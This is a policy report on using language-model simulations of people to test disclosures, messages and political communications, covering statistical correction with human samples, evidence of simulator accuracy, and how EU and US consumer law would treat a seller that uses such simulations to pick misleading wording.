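Regulators rarely have the customer records that companies hold. A regulator can't run A/B tests on a bank's website, and it may get only one chance to choose the wording of a mandatory label. A human simulator could therefore be more useful to a regulator than to a large company, as long as it responds to a new label as people would.

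### Why simulate people first

A policy designed for ideal choosers can fail with real people. An ideal chooser reads the whole contract, so it makes no difference whether a fee appears in large print on the first page or in a footnote on page 12. A regulator who expected this of customers would check only that the information was accurate and complete, and might approve a label that hardly anyone understood.

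A trial with real people can reveal the problem, but it takes time and money. In the credit card test by Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, cardholders' debt had still not clearly fallen after six months. Many policies never get a trial. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have had a randomised trial, in which chance decides who takes part.

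Some tests would also harm the participants. To find out which false claims about vaccines are the most persuasive, a health agency would have to show them to people, some of whom might then refuse a vaccine. Using simulated people would avoid this risk. Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. People spreading false claims would also want to know which ones are the most persuasive. Bickley warns that the model could help someone choose the most harmful of several existing messages, even if it refused to write one.

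### Checking a fee disclosure

Suppose a prepaid card costs $5 a month, but the company waives the fee in any month when the customer deposits at least $500. The current label reads "$5 monthly fee, waived with qualifying deposits". A regulator is considering a longer one: "You pay $5 for every month in which you pay in less than $500. This could cost you $60 a year."

The regulator first chooses what to measure. It asks people what the card would cost over a year for someone who pays in $300 a month. The right answer is $60. It doesn't ask whether the label is clear, because people sometimes think they have understood a label when they haven't. The regulator also decides in advance that the new label must raise the share of correct answers by at least 10 percentage points to justify the cost of the change. If it waited for the results, officials could pick whichever measure favoured the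 label they liked.

Next, the regulator writes persona prompts that match the card's customers in age, income and education, and shows each simulated customer one of the labels at random. No simulated customer sees both, because a model that saw both might guess which one was supposed to be better. Finally, 400 real customers answer the same question, 200 for each label. Imagine that these are the results:

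| | Correct with old label | Correct with new label | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated customers | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 400 real customers | 40% | 52% | 12 points |

The simulator correctly predicts that the new label helps, but it greatly overestimates how well real customers understand both labels, and it also overestimates the improvement. The human result has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true improvement could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. The margin for the simulated customers is less than 2 points, but it covers only how much the result might change if the regulator ran the same simulator again, not the simulator's mistakes about people.

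The simulated figures would also be a poor basis for choosing the human trial's sample size. The trial would need about 60 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 90%, but about 270 per label for the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 52%.

### Correcting the simulator with a small human sample

The regulator can combine the two sets of results. It simulates each of the 400 real participants, using the same kinds of facts about them as in the other persona prompts, and compares each person's answer with that of their simulated counterpart. Then

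corrected average = simulated average + average of (human answer − simulated answer).

Suppose that the counterparts of the people who saw the old label were right 71% of the time, and the counterparts of those who saw the new one 88% of the time. The corrected figures are

old label: 70 + (40 − 71) = 39%,

new label: 90 + (52 − 88) = 54%,

so the improvement is 15 points. The simulator's general overestimate of people's understanding cancels out, because it affects both simulated figures in each sum. What remains is an adjustment for who happened to take part. With the new label, the participants' counterparts did slightly worse than simulated customers in general. This suggests that the participants were slightly worse than average at such questions, so the formula raises their result by 2 points.

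The adjustment helps only if the simulator can tell which people will struggle. Otherwise it adds random error. The regulator can limit this by giving the adjustment a weight, w:

corrected average = human average + w × (simulated average for all customers − simulated average for the participants).

A weight of 1 gives the same result as the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Suppose that simulated answers vary as much as human ones, and that r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their counterparts. With unlimited simulations, the variance of the corrected average (its standard error squared) is

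1 + w² − 2wr

times the variance of the human average alone. This is smallest when w equals r, which makes it 1 − r². With the best weight, 200 people are therefore worth 200/(1 − r²) people without a simulator.

| Correlation | What 200 people are worth with a weight of 1 | What they are worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

At a correlation of 0.2, like that of the American digital twins, applying the full adjustment is worse than using no simulator. In the card example, a weight of 0.2 gives 39.8% for the old label and 52.4% for the new one, an improvement of 12.6 points.

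Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several methods of this kind make an experiment more precise. Their software helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between human participants and simulated answers. They consider it unreliable to replace people entirely with simulated responses. None of these methods can correct the forecast for a label that no real person has seen, because researchers can't measure the gap between simulated and human responses to it.

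### How well simulators predict past experiments

A regulator considering a new label must judge the simulator by its record on earlier experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They gave the model a description of an imaginary participant, the material that one group had seen, and the question. They then compared the groups' average simulated answers to predict the treatment effects. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85, and human forecasters did no better.

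This correlation describes how well the model ranks the average effects of different treatments. It can't go into the formula for the value of 200 people, which uses the correlation between individual people and their simulated counterparts. Individual answers are much harder to predict, as the American twins showed.

The version published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again found a strong correlation between predicted and actual effects, but the predicted effects were systematically too large. According to Bickley, they were about twice the real size, and combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The model also predicted the responses of white and Republican participants somewhat better.

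A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still mislead a regulator about whether to adopt one. Suppose three labels improve understanding by 2, 4 and 7 points, and a simulator predicts 4, 8 and 14. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements is exactly 1. But if a label must improve understanding by at least 10 points to be worth its cost, a regulator relying on the simulator would adopt the third label when all three should be rejected.

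The *Nature* article also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many ways of achieving the same goal. The correlations were lower here, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. Predicting their results is closer to a regulator's task of choosing among 20 versions of one label. It is probably harder because the versions differ less in their effects than treatments from unrelated experiments do.

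Tests by other researchers have had mixed results. In Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models help predict results*, GPT-4's forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. A single experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4 would do on others, but the gap between the two models shows that a regulator would have to test each one separately.

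Field experiments, in which people behave as they normally would, are a more demanding test than surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that language models correctly predicted 78% of results from 276 experiments in economics. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 70% of published experiments found the effect their designers expected, someone who always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. The predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

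Predicting who will benefit from a policy is also harder than predicting whether it works on average. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a new label might help experienced customers but confuse new ones. A regulator who wants to protect vulnerable customers may care more about such differences than about the average effect.

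Anthis, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2025), thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements. One approach is to train a model on past experiments, as Centaur's developers did. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies not in the training data, the paper's best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the same model without this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o. The model has 14 billion parameters, so it is small enough for a regulator to run on its own computers, and the researchers have released it along with the data.

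### Messages for people who want to stop smoking

Public health agencies send messages to help people quit smoking, and a simulator might help choose the right message for each person. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ratings from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planned to try within a month. Each had rated ten messages on a five-point scale for content quality and for how much the message would help them cope with a craving and quit or smoke less.

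Han and colleagues built digital twins with five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each twin received facts about one person, such as how much they smoked, and their ratings of seven of the messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three. The table shows the best results. For the last column, the researchers grouped the ratings into positive, neutral and negative.

| What the person rated | Exact rating correct | Positive, neutral or negative correct |
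|---|---|---|
| Content | 49% | 75% |
| Help with cravings | 45% | 66% |
| Help with quitting | 49% | 70% |

Language models without the person's earlier ratings predicted at most 39% of the ratings exactly, and conventional statistical models at most 38%. But the conventional models were at a disadvantage because they used only facts about the person, not the seven earlier ratings. The comparison also didn't include a simple rule that predicted each person's usual rating. Because some people rate everything highly, such a rule might have done nearly as well as the twins.

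Twins can be useful even if they don't predict every rating correctly. When the researchers used the twins to pick the best messages overall, people rated these messages higher on average than messages picked at random. Their average rating was less than half a point below that of the messages people actually rated best.

People may also rate a message highly without giving up smoking. Earlier research suggests that ratings and quitting are related, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not fully capture a message's effect on behaviour. An agency could use the twins to cut 124 messages to ten, then send each of the ten to a group of smokers and measure how many are still smoking six months later.

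### Remembered results and missing differences

A simulator may predict a past experiment correctly because its training text included the result. Aher and colleagues, who proposed an early version of these tests, raised this problem in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*. They wrote that a model should ideally not be trained on data from the experiment it simulates, but that this is hard to ensure when another organisation trained it on a vast amount of text.

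Memory can't explain most of GPT-4's success in the *Nature* article, because the correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before the model's training data ended. But memory can still mislead a regulator in a particular case. The American twins, for example, showed a default effect in a famous experiment but not in a new one. The safest test uses unpublished trials, which regulators may have in their own files. Those files are more useful for testing if they stay private.

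Simulated people also tend to be too similar to one another. This can make a small effect look important, because researchers often judge an effect by comparing it with how much people differ. Suppose a label raises a product's average rating by half a point on a ten-point scale. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the effect size is 0.25, which usually counts as small. If simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same half-point increase has an effect size of 1, which counts as very large.

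Adding more simulated customers doesn't solve this problem. If the model can produce only three misreadings of the card's fee, 10,000 simulated customers will make only those three. A small trial in which people explain their answers could reveal a fourth, such as thinking that the $500 is a minimum balance rather than a monthly deposit.

### When people adapt to the policy

A simulator that predicts today's behaviour well can still fail once a new policy is in force. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that behaviour under one policy is a poor guide to behaviour under another, because people take the policy into account when they make decisions.

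In the card example, customers who learn about the $500 rule might pay in $500 each month and withdraw it the next day. The company could respond by raising the limit to $800. It could also replace the monthly fee with a charge of $1 for each cash withdrawal. A customer who withdraws cash six times a month would then pay $6 instead of $5, and the regulator's label would no longer show the fee that customers pay. Customers may also stop reading the label once they have seen it on every card.

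Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what they can afford. A language model has some advantage here over a formula fitted to old data, because a regulator can ask it what a customer or a company would do under the new rule. Its answer may well include the trick with the $500. But the experiments described above mostly measured immediate responses, so they are weak evidence that a simulator can predict how many customers will use the trick a year later.

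A small human trial has the same limitation. Participants see the label once, before they have got used to it and before any company has changed its fees. The regulator could introduce the label in one region first and keep measuring what customers pay in total, including fees that the label doesn't cover.

### A higher standard of validation

The job training study by Chetty and colleagues shows how thoroughly researchers can check a method before they rely on it. Its "digital twins" are statistical predictions of what participants would have earned without the training, based on their work history, industry, neighbourhood and other characteristics. They are not language models or simulated people. The researchers trained the model on tax records of people who had not taken part in a programme, drawn from data covering 327 million American adults, and compared its predictions with the actual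 earnings of 105,216 participants.

These estimates could be wrong, because people who sign up for training may be more motivated than others with the same work history, and might have earned more without it. Earlier researchers mainly used randomised trials to test whether this kind of method was free of bias. Chetty and colleagues allow for bias, and use 37 trials of 24 programmes to measure how large the errors are and how much they vary. The typical error was about as large as that of the trials, and 60% smaller than with the statistical methods of earlier studies. The researchers could then estimate the effects of programmes that had never been trialled, and how uncertain each estimate was.

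A regulator could check a simulator of label readers in the same way. Suppose that it simulates 37 earlier label trials and finds that the predicted improvements are 9 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the simulator predicts an improvement of 20 points for a new label, the regulator should expect about 11 points, and can be roughly 95% confident that the true figure is between 3 and 19. This is much more informative than a statement that the simulator is 85% accurate. (Chance errors in the old trials account for part of the variation, so a full calculation would allow for them.)

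The calculation assumes the simulator will be about as wrong on the new label as it was on the old ones. This is reasonable for another fee label on a card, but not for a spoken warning from a chatbot. Chetty and colleagues have an advantage over a policy simulator because they estimate the effects of programmes people have already attended and can observe what those people earned. Their method can't predict the effect of a programme that doesn't exist yet. Chetty has a financial interest in the method because he leads Opportunity Capital, which builds on it to invest in training programmes.

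Software can do part of the work of rebuilding dozens of old trials. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns the description of a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. The tool also points out where the description is incomplete or contradictory. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew well, and together they reviewed 98 such problems. They thought the tool would be useful for planning studies, but stressed that simulated results can't replace evidence from people.

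### Use by governments

None of the studies described here reports a government or regulator basing a decision on simulated people. The FCA runs a testing programme for banks, but none of the programme's reported uses requires simulated customers. In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on language models as stand-ins for people in simulated environments, but they were studying the method, not testing a proposed law.

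Bickley writes that people increasingly discuss using simulated respondents in public consultations. The case for this is weaker than the case for using them to test a label. A consultation lets people object to a policy and raise matters officials have overlooked, and those who will have to live with the policy have a right to be heard that simulated people don't have. A government could still use simulated answers to find confusing questions before sending a consultation to the public.

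### Simulated voters

During the British general election of 2024, the polling company Ipsos showed AI personas the statements of local candidates in *Marginal Moments*. Four out of five then preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Such statements are very unlikely to change the minds of 80% of real voters, so this looks like an extreme case of the exaggerated effects in the *Nature* article. Ipsos says that its personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and are probably most useful for developing early ideas.

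*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes conditions for political parties that want to replace focus groups (discussions among six to ten people) with simulations. The conditions depend on the focus group's purpose, the damage a wrong answer could do, and how closely the simulated voters are tied to data about real ones.

| Purpose and risk | Minimum requirement |
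|---|---|
| Comparing messages for internal discussion only | Invented personas or simulated voters built from data |
| Comparing messages for limited decisions that the party can reverse | Simulated voters built from data, preferably checked against human answers |
| Comparing messages for advertising or targeting voters | Simulated voters checked against human answers, and a test on real people before the party uses the message |
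| Finding out how people form their views in discussion | A human focus group, whatever the risk |

The strictest rule applies to discussions because language models tend to be agreeable and to drift from their assigned personas. Novelli and colleagues describe earlier research in which simulated opponents in a political debate still followed the model's own norms. Novelli explains in Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that language models imitate average behaviour well but not outliers, who can change other people's minds.

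However accurate the simulation was, a party would be forbidden to simulate another party's voters to design attacks, use simulated voters to discourage particular groups from voting, or use them to make disinformation more effective. Novelli and colleagues admit that these bans would be hard to enforce, because an outsider would struggle to tell whether a party had simulated its opponents' voters to attack them or to win them over.

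Nobody has tested whether parties that follow these conditions make better decisions, but the conditions fit the evidence from past experiments fairly well. Simulators are better at ranking messages than at measuring their effects, so it makes sense to use them to shorten a list of messages and to require tests with real people before a costly decision. Regulators could adopt much the same rules for labels. To guard against officials who run simulations until they get the answer they want, regulators could also follow Novelli and colleagues' recommendation that the people who commission a simulation should not interpret it.

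They also warn that relying on simulations could gradually erode a party's ability to listen to voters, which no single test would reveal. A simulation takes hours and a human focus group takes weeks, so a party in a hurry will usually choose the simulation. After several elections, its staff may have lost listening skills such as how to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. A party that had never been able to afford focus groups would have less of this skill to lose.

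Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a different objection in the interview with Karpas. Politicians influence what the public thinks about. If they use an AI system to learn what people want and then repeat it in speeches, the public may adopt views that began in the simulation. A later survey of real people could then match the simulator's predictions partly because politicians had acted on them.

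## Consumer protection and AI law on exploiting mistakes

A regulator can test labels on simulated people to find the wording customers understand best, but a seller can use the same method to find the wording they understand worst. Suppose an online photo service costs $20 for the first year and then renews automatically for $80. The company has a human simulator read 500 versions of the order page as 1,000 customers, and asks each one what the second year will cost. With the plainest version, 10% of the simulated customers miss the renewal fee. The company instead shows all its real customers a version that still states the fee but that led 45% of the simulated customers to miss it.

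Simulators tend to exaggerate effects, so suppose 30% of real customers miss the fee, compared with 10% on the plain page. If 100,000 people subscribe, the wording causes 20,000 of them to miss the fee. If each of them pays it once, they lose up to $1.6 million in total. Whether the company has broken the law depends on which law applies.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of uses of AI. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

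Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The photo service could argue that its simulator deployed no technique, because it only helped choose the wording, which an ordinary web page displayed. A regulator could reply that the ban also covers the use of an AI system, and that the page resulted from that use. The service's argument would be much weaker if a sales chatbot had made up the wording during a conversation.

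The wording looks purposefully manipulative, though not subliminal, since customers can read it. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines include techniques that exploit cognitive biases in this category, and the company searched for the page where most people would overlook a cost.

Lawyers disagree about how much intent the ban requires, partly because they are discussing three different intentions: to deceive, to change behaviour and to cause harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that nobody needs to have intended to deceive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that an effect on behaviour is enough, even an unintended one. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring that the system's provider or user intended significant harm, but under the Act's preamble that intention is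 unnecessary if harm results. The photo service therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that it wanted only the money.

The technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is probably true of many of the 20,000 customers but not all, since some would have paid $80 knowingly. Showing the plain page to a random group of customers would reveal how many would have.

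Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. It includes financial harm, as the law firm Freshfields notes, but $80 is not a significant loss for most people. The ban also covers harm to groups, and a combined loss of $1.6 million might count as significant for a group of customers. But the Act has no rule for adding up small losses, so the ban might well not apply to the photo service. A lender that used the same method to hide $3,000 in loan charges would be much more likely to fall under it.

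Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities, which EPR, a European network of disability services, explains must be due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. That list does not include being in a hurry or bad with small print, so the ban does not cover a page that the photo service shows to everyone. It might apply if the company simulated people with heavy debts and showed the winning page to visitors from a debt advice site. Freshfields gives a similar example of insurers using AI to exploit lower-income customers' situation and charge them more.

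Neither ban covers the search for persuasive wording as such. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines do not treat AI-personalised advertising as inherently manipulative. Even subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking fall outside the prohibition, because they are unlikely to cause significant harm.

### The average consumer

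The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), an EU law from 2005, fits the photo service better because it applies whether or not a seller used AI. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a general safety net that covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. A seller breaches the directive by hiding important information, or presenting it unclearly, if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority doesn't have to prove intent or a large loss.

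The legal test is based on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The photo service would argue that such a person would read the page and see the fee. Under the directive's preamble, judges decide how a typical consumer would react, and the test is not statistical, so even proof that 30% of customers missed the fee would not settle the case.

A more careful seller could exploit this gap by discarding every version of the page that its lawyers consider unclear, then using the simulator to choose, from the rest, the one that most people misread. A judge who read that page slowly, already knowing about the fee, might find nothing wrong with it.

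A 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakens this defence. In *Compass Banca*, a case about a lender that offered loans and insurance together, the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but ruled that offering them together was not automatically unfair. A consumer authority can therefore argue that a reasonable person would miss the photo service's fee because of how the page directs attention, but it needs evidence about this particular page. The company's own simulation would be good initial evidence.

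Courts can also judge a practice from the point of view of a vulnerable group, such as children. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that anyone can be vulnerable online and that the definition of the average consumer should reflect this. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes a similar argument, citing exhaustion, loneliness and money worries. The experiment by Pilli and Nallur supports this argument, since a demanding conversation could make participants more susceptible to framing even though they would not have been considered a vulnerable group.

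### American law

In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* notes that such laws still apply to AI, although legislators did not design them for systems that are so opaque and change so often.

The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It does not have to prove intent, and under its own policy, misleading a significant minority of reasonable customers is enough. Evidence that 30% of customers missed the fee could therefore count for more in the US than in Europe.

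A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC treats a small loss to many people as potentially substantial, so the size of the $1.6 million loss is less of an obstacle to a claim here than under the AI Act. The photo service would argue that customers could have avoided the loss by reading the page. Its own simulation undermines that argument, because 45% of the simulated customers got the fee wrong even with the whole page in their prompts.

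Two more specific laws come closer to covering the renewal fee. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which the FTC used against Amazon over Prime, requires online sellers to disclose the terms of an automatic renewal clearly before taking payment details, and to obtain informed consent. A separate law on financial products bans "abusive" practices, such as taking unreasonable advantage of customers' lack of understanding of the costs. This ban is close to this report's definition of exploitation, but it doesn't apply to the renewal fee because photo storage is not a financial product.

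New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, generally requires sellers that use a customer's personal data to set that customer's price to print this notice near the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." EU law has required a similar notice since 2022. The photo service charges everyone $80, so it doesn't need the notice. If it used browsing history to set each customer's fee between $60 and $100, it would have to print the notice, but the notice would not tell customers whether they were paying more than others. It would also do little to help customers who overlooked the fee.

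### Where the Digital Fairness Act stands

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, but it is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Until then, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) remains in place. The act would replace it with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state and keep most of the directive's substance.

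Article 10 would ban online pages that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices covered by the UCPD. Article 10 would apply to every trader with a website or app, including the photo service. The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. Examples include false claims of low stock and pre-ticked boxes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). A confusing sentence about a fee is harder to put on such a list, so an authority would probably have to prove that it misled people. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for infringements across much of the EU.

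The rules on subscriptions might protect the photo service's customers even if nobody proved anything about the wording. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent*, explains that before a free trial became a paid contract, a company would have to remind customers and get their active acceptance. Other articles cover reminders before automatic renewals. The photo service charges for the first year, so it would seem to need only a reminder. Many people do nothing when they get such a message, and they would then be charged $80 unless the company needed their acceptance.

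The company could also use its simulator to find the reminder that the fewest people would read. Article 29 might prevent this. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a ban on any conduct, including page design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

The proposal does less about temporary weaknesses. Sibony and colleagues welcome that it recognises personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which probably excludes a customer who is merely tired. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also notes that the Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposed article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive data,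 such as health records.

The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects to the overlap with current law (*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026), and retailers in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) want better enforcement without new burdens on companies that already comply. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often covers deceptive design, but thinks it has failed because authorities have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. If that is right, better evidence would help more than additional enforcement staff.

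### Before the customer sees the page

The table shows how changes to the photo service's plan would affect its legal position. Its entries are judgments about how the rules seem to apply, since no court has decided such a case.

| What the company does | AI Act | UCPD | US federal law | New York pricing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows everyone the misleading page | Doubtful, because each loss is small | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Does not apply |
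| Shows the misleading page to people in debt | Possibly illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Does not apply |
| States the fee clearly but sets it from each customer's data | Probably legal | Probably legal | Probably legal | Requires a notice |
| Runs the simulation but uses the plain page | Legal | Legal | Legal | Does not apply |

The last row is reasonable, because a company that wants to remove confusing wording has to find it first. But it means that the simulation itself breaks none of these laws. Outsiders see only the result, and they can't tell from the misleading page that there were 499 others or what the company expected customers to misunderstand.

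Privacy law may not help either. European data protection law applies if the company builds digital twins from its customers' records, and those customers can ask what it holds about them. But if the company invents its simulated customers, there may be no personal data to ask for, and the company could still learn that people in general overlook a fee that follows a long sentence about free storage.

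Intent can also be hard to establish. The company might hire an agency that runs the simulation and delivers only the winning page, so its managers can truthfully say they never saw a prediction. Or it might tell the software to maximise revenue without mentioning the fee. The misleading page then wins because customers who miss the fee are less likely to cancel, but the records show only that it earned the most.

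### Records, audits and intent

One remedy is to require companies to keep records of how they design their pages. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, proposed in its position paper on the Digital Fairness Act that services keep design logs, run fairness tests and assess the impact of systems that influence decisions. It also wanted to let regulators examine the data companies use for optimisation. A useful record of a simulation would include the goal given to the software, the versions it compared, its predictions and the company's choice.

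Storage would cost very little, since the photo service's 500,000 simulated answers, at 1,000 characters each, take up about half a gigabyte. Staff time and legal advice would cost more, and small shops would find these costs hardest to bear. A law could reduce this burden by requiring the companies that sell simulators to keep the records. That would also make it harder for a business to leave the evidence with its agency.

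A duty to keep records gives companies a reason not to ask questions whose answers could count against them. The photo service could measure only revenue and never ask its simulated customers what the second year costs. *The behavioural science of online harm and manipulation* (Costa and Halpern, 2019) proposed a rule for terms and privacy notices that would also solve this problem. Regulators would set an acceptable average level of understanding, and businesses would have to keep testing whether their customers reached it. If at least 85% of customers had to know the renewal fee and only 70% did, the photo service's page would fail, whatever its managers had intended.

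An outside auditor can measure the same thing without the simulation records. If the auditor shows 200 people the company's page and 200 others the plain one, and 30% of the first group miss the fee compared with 10% of the second, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8. This would be strong evidence that the wording misleads people. In the Consumer Reports survey, 51% of Americans said independent audits would increase their trust in a financial company's use of AI. That doesn't show that audits work, especially if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

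The records add evidence of what the company knew. This evidence matters more for punishment than for showing that a page is misleading under the UCPD or deceptive under American law, which doesn't require it. For example, to obtain civil penalties under the 2010 law on online renewals, the FTC has to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rules.

Laws could go further and presume intent when a company's own tests had predicted the mistake. None of the laws described here does this. A workable version might apply only if the company's simulation predicted that clearly more people would misunderstand a page than a plainer one it had also tested, and the company then used the more confusing page. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that real customers understood the page.

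Without the comparison to a plainer page, the rule would punish companies that test in order to improve. Some simulated customers will misunderstand any page, so a company that chose the clearest of its 500 pages would still have test records in which 10% of customers were predicted to miss the fee. The rule would also need a minimum difference between the pages, because with 1,000 simulated customers per page, a gap of one or two percentage points could be chance, and even a larger gap might shrink by half with real people. These problems are much less likely to account for a 35-point gap.

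However, a simulation that predicts no mistakes should count for little in the company's defence. Simulated customers are usually more attentive and rational than real ones, so they may notice a fee that people overlook. A prediction that customers will make a mistake is therefore stronger evidence than a prediction that they won't.

Companies could object that the presumption would turn ordinary marketing into evidence of guilt, because all advertisers look for wording that sells. Limiting the presumption to facts customers need, such as the price, the length of the contract and how to cancel, would answer most of the objection, since companies could still test slogans freely. But a company could also draw attention away from the fee with a huge banner about free storage, so a test of whether customers understand the fee would have to show them the whole page, not only the sentence about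 the fee.

### Telling customers about the targeting

Instead of relying on investigations, a law could require companies to tell customers about the simulation. No experiment described in this report tested such a notice, but several tested similar ones. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels made people better at spotting the promoted books but did not significantly reduce how many chose one. Apparently, many people can recognise an attempt to steer their choice and still go along with it.

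George Loewenstein and colleagues found something similar with default effects in 2015. People filled in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life care, with some answers already selected. The defaults still influenced people's choices when the researchers pointed out the defaults, and even when people could change their answers.

Notices about personal data can have a larger effect. In 2019 Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John reported that advertisements became less effective when people learned that a company had tracked them across other websites or guessed facts about them. Explanations that people found acceptable did not reduce an advertisement's effectiveness, and could increase it on a site they trusted. A notice saying "We tested this page on simulated customers" might sound acceptable, or even reassuring.

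Warnings seem to work better when people can check what they are being warned about. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, students could look at the sample and decide for themselves, and those who had read how often the AI was wrong made fewer errors. Telling customers "You will pay $80 next year" gives them something to check, unlike telling them only that the company used a simulator.

Even a well-written notice doesn't help customers who don't read it. Costa and Halpern counted 36,275 words in PayPal's terms and conditions, more than in *Hamlet*, and concluded that such disclosures are largely ineffective. A company with a simulator could also choose the wording of a compulsory notice that customers are most likely to ignore. New York's law prevents this by prescribing the exact words, but the seller still designs the rest of the page. A regulator that prescribed the sentence about the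 renewal fee would therefore have to test it on the seller's real page, with the banner about free storage above it.

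## Safeguards on the models and disclosure of simulated evidence

Consumer protection laws apply mainly once a company has shown customers something. The people who build and use behaviour models can act earlier. They can limit who gets a model, ask permission from the people it imitates, report simulated evidence honestly, and label models designed to make mistakes.

### Open and restricted models

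Anyone can download Centaur. The researchers who interviewed about a thousand Americans in 2024 were more cautious. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, set three levels of access:

| Material | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Computer code, questionnaires and overall results | Anyone |
| Each person's survey answers, without names, and the answers of their simulation | Academic researchers who apply |
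| The interviews and the simulations built from them | Nobody for commercial purposes, though participants agreed that other academics might get access |

The two releases carry different risks. Centaur doesn't simulate any particular person, so the main danger is that someone will use its predictions to exploit people. The interviews cover people's life stories, including any experience of arrest, and replacing names with pseudonyms doesn't make them anonymous. The restrictions therefore mainly protect the participants, and do little to stop a seller from building digital twins of its own customers.

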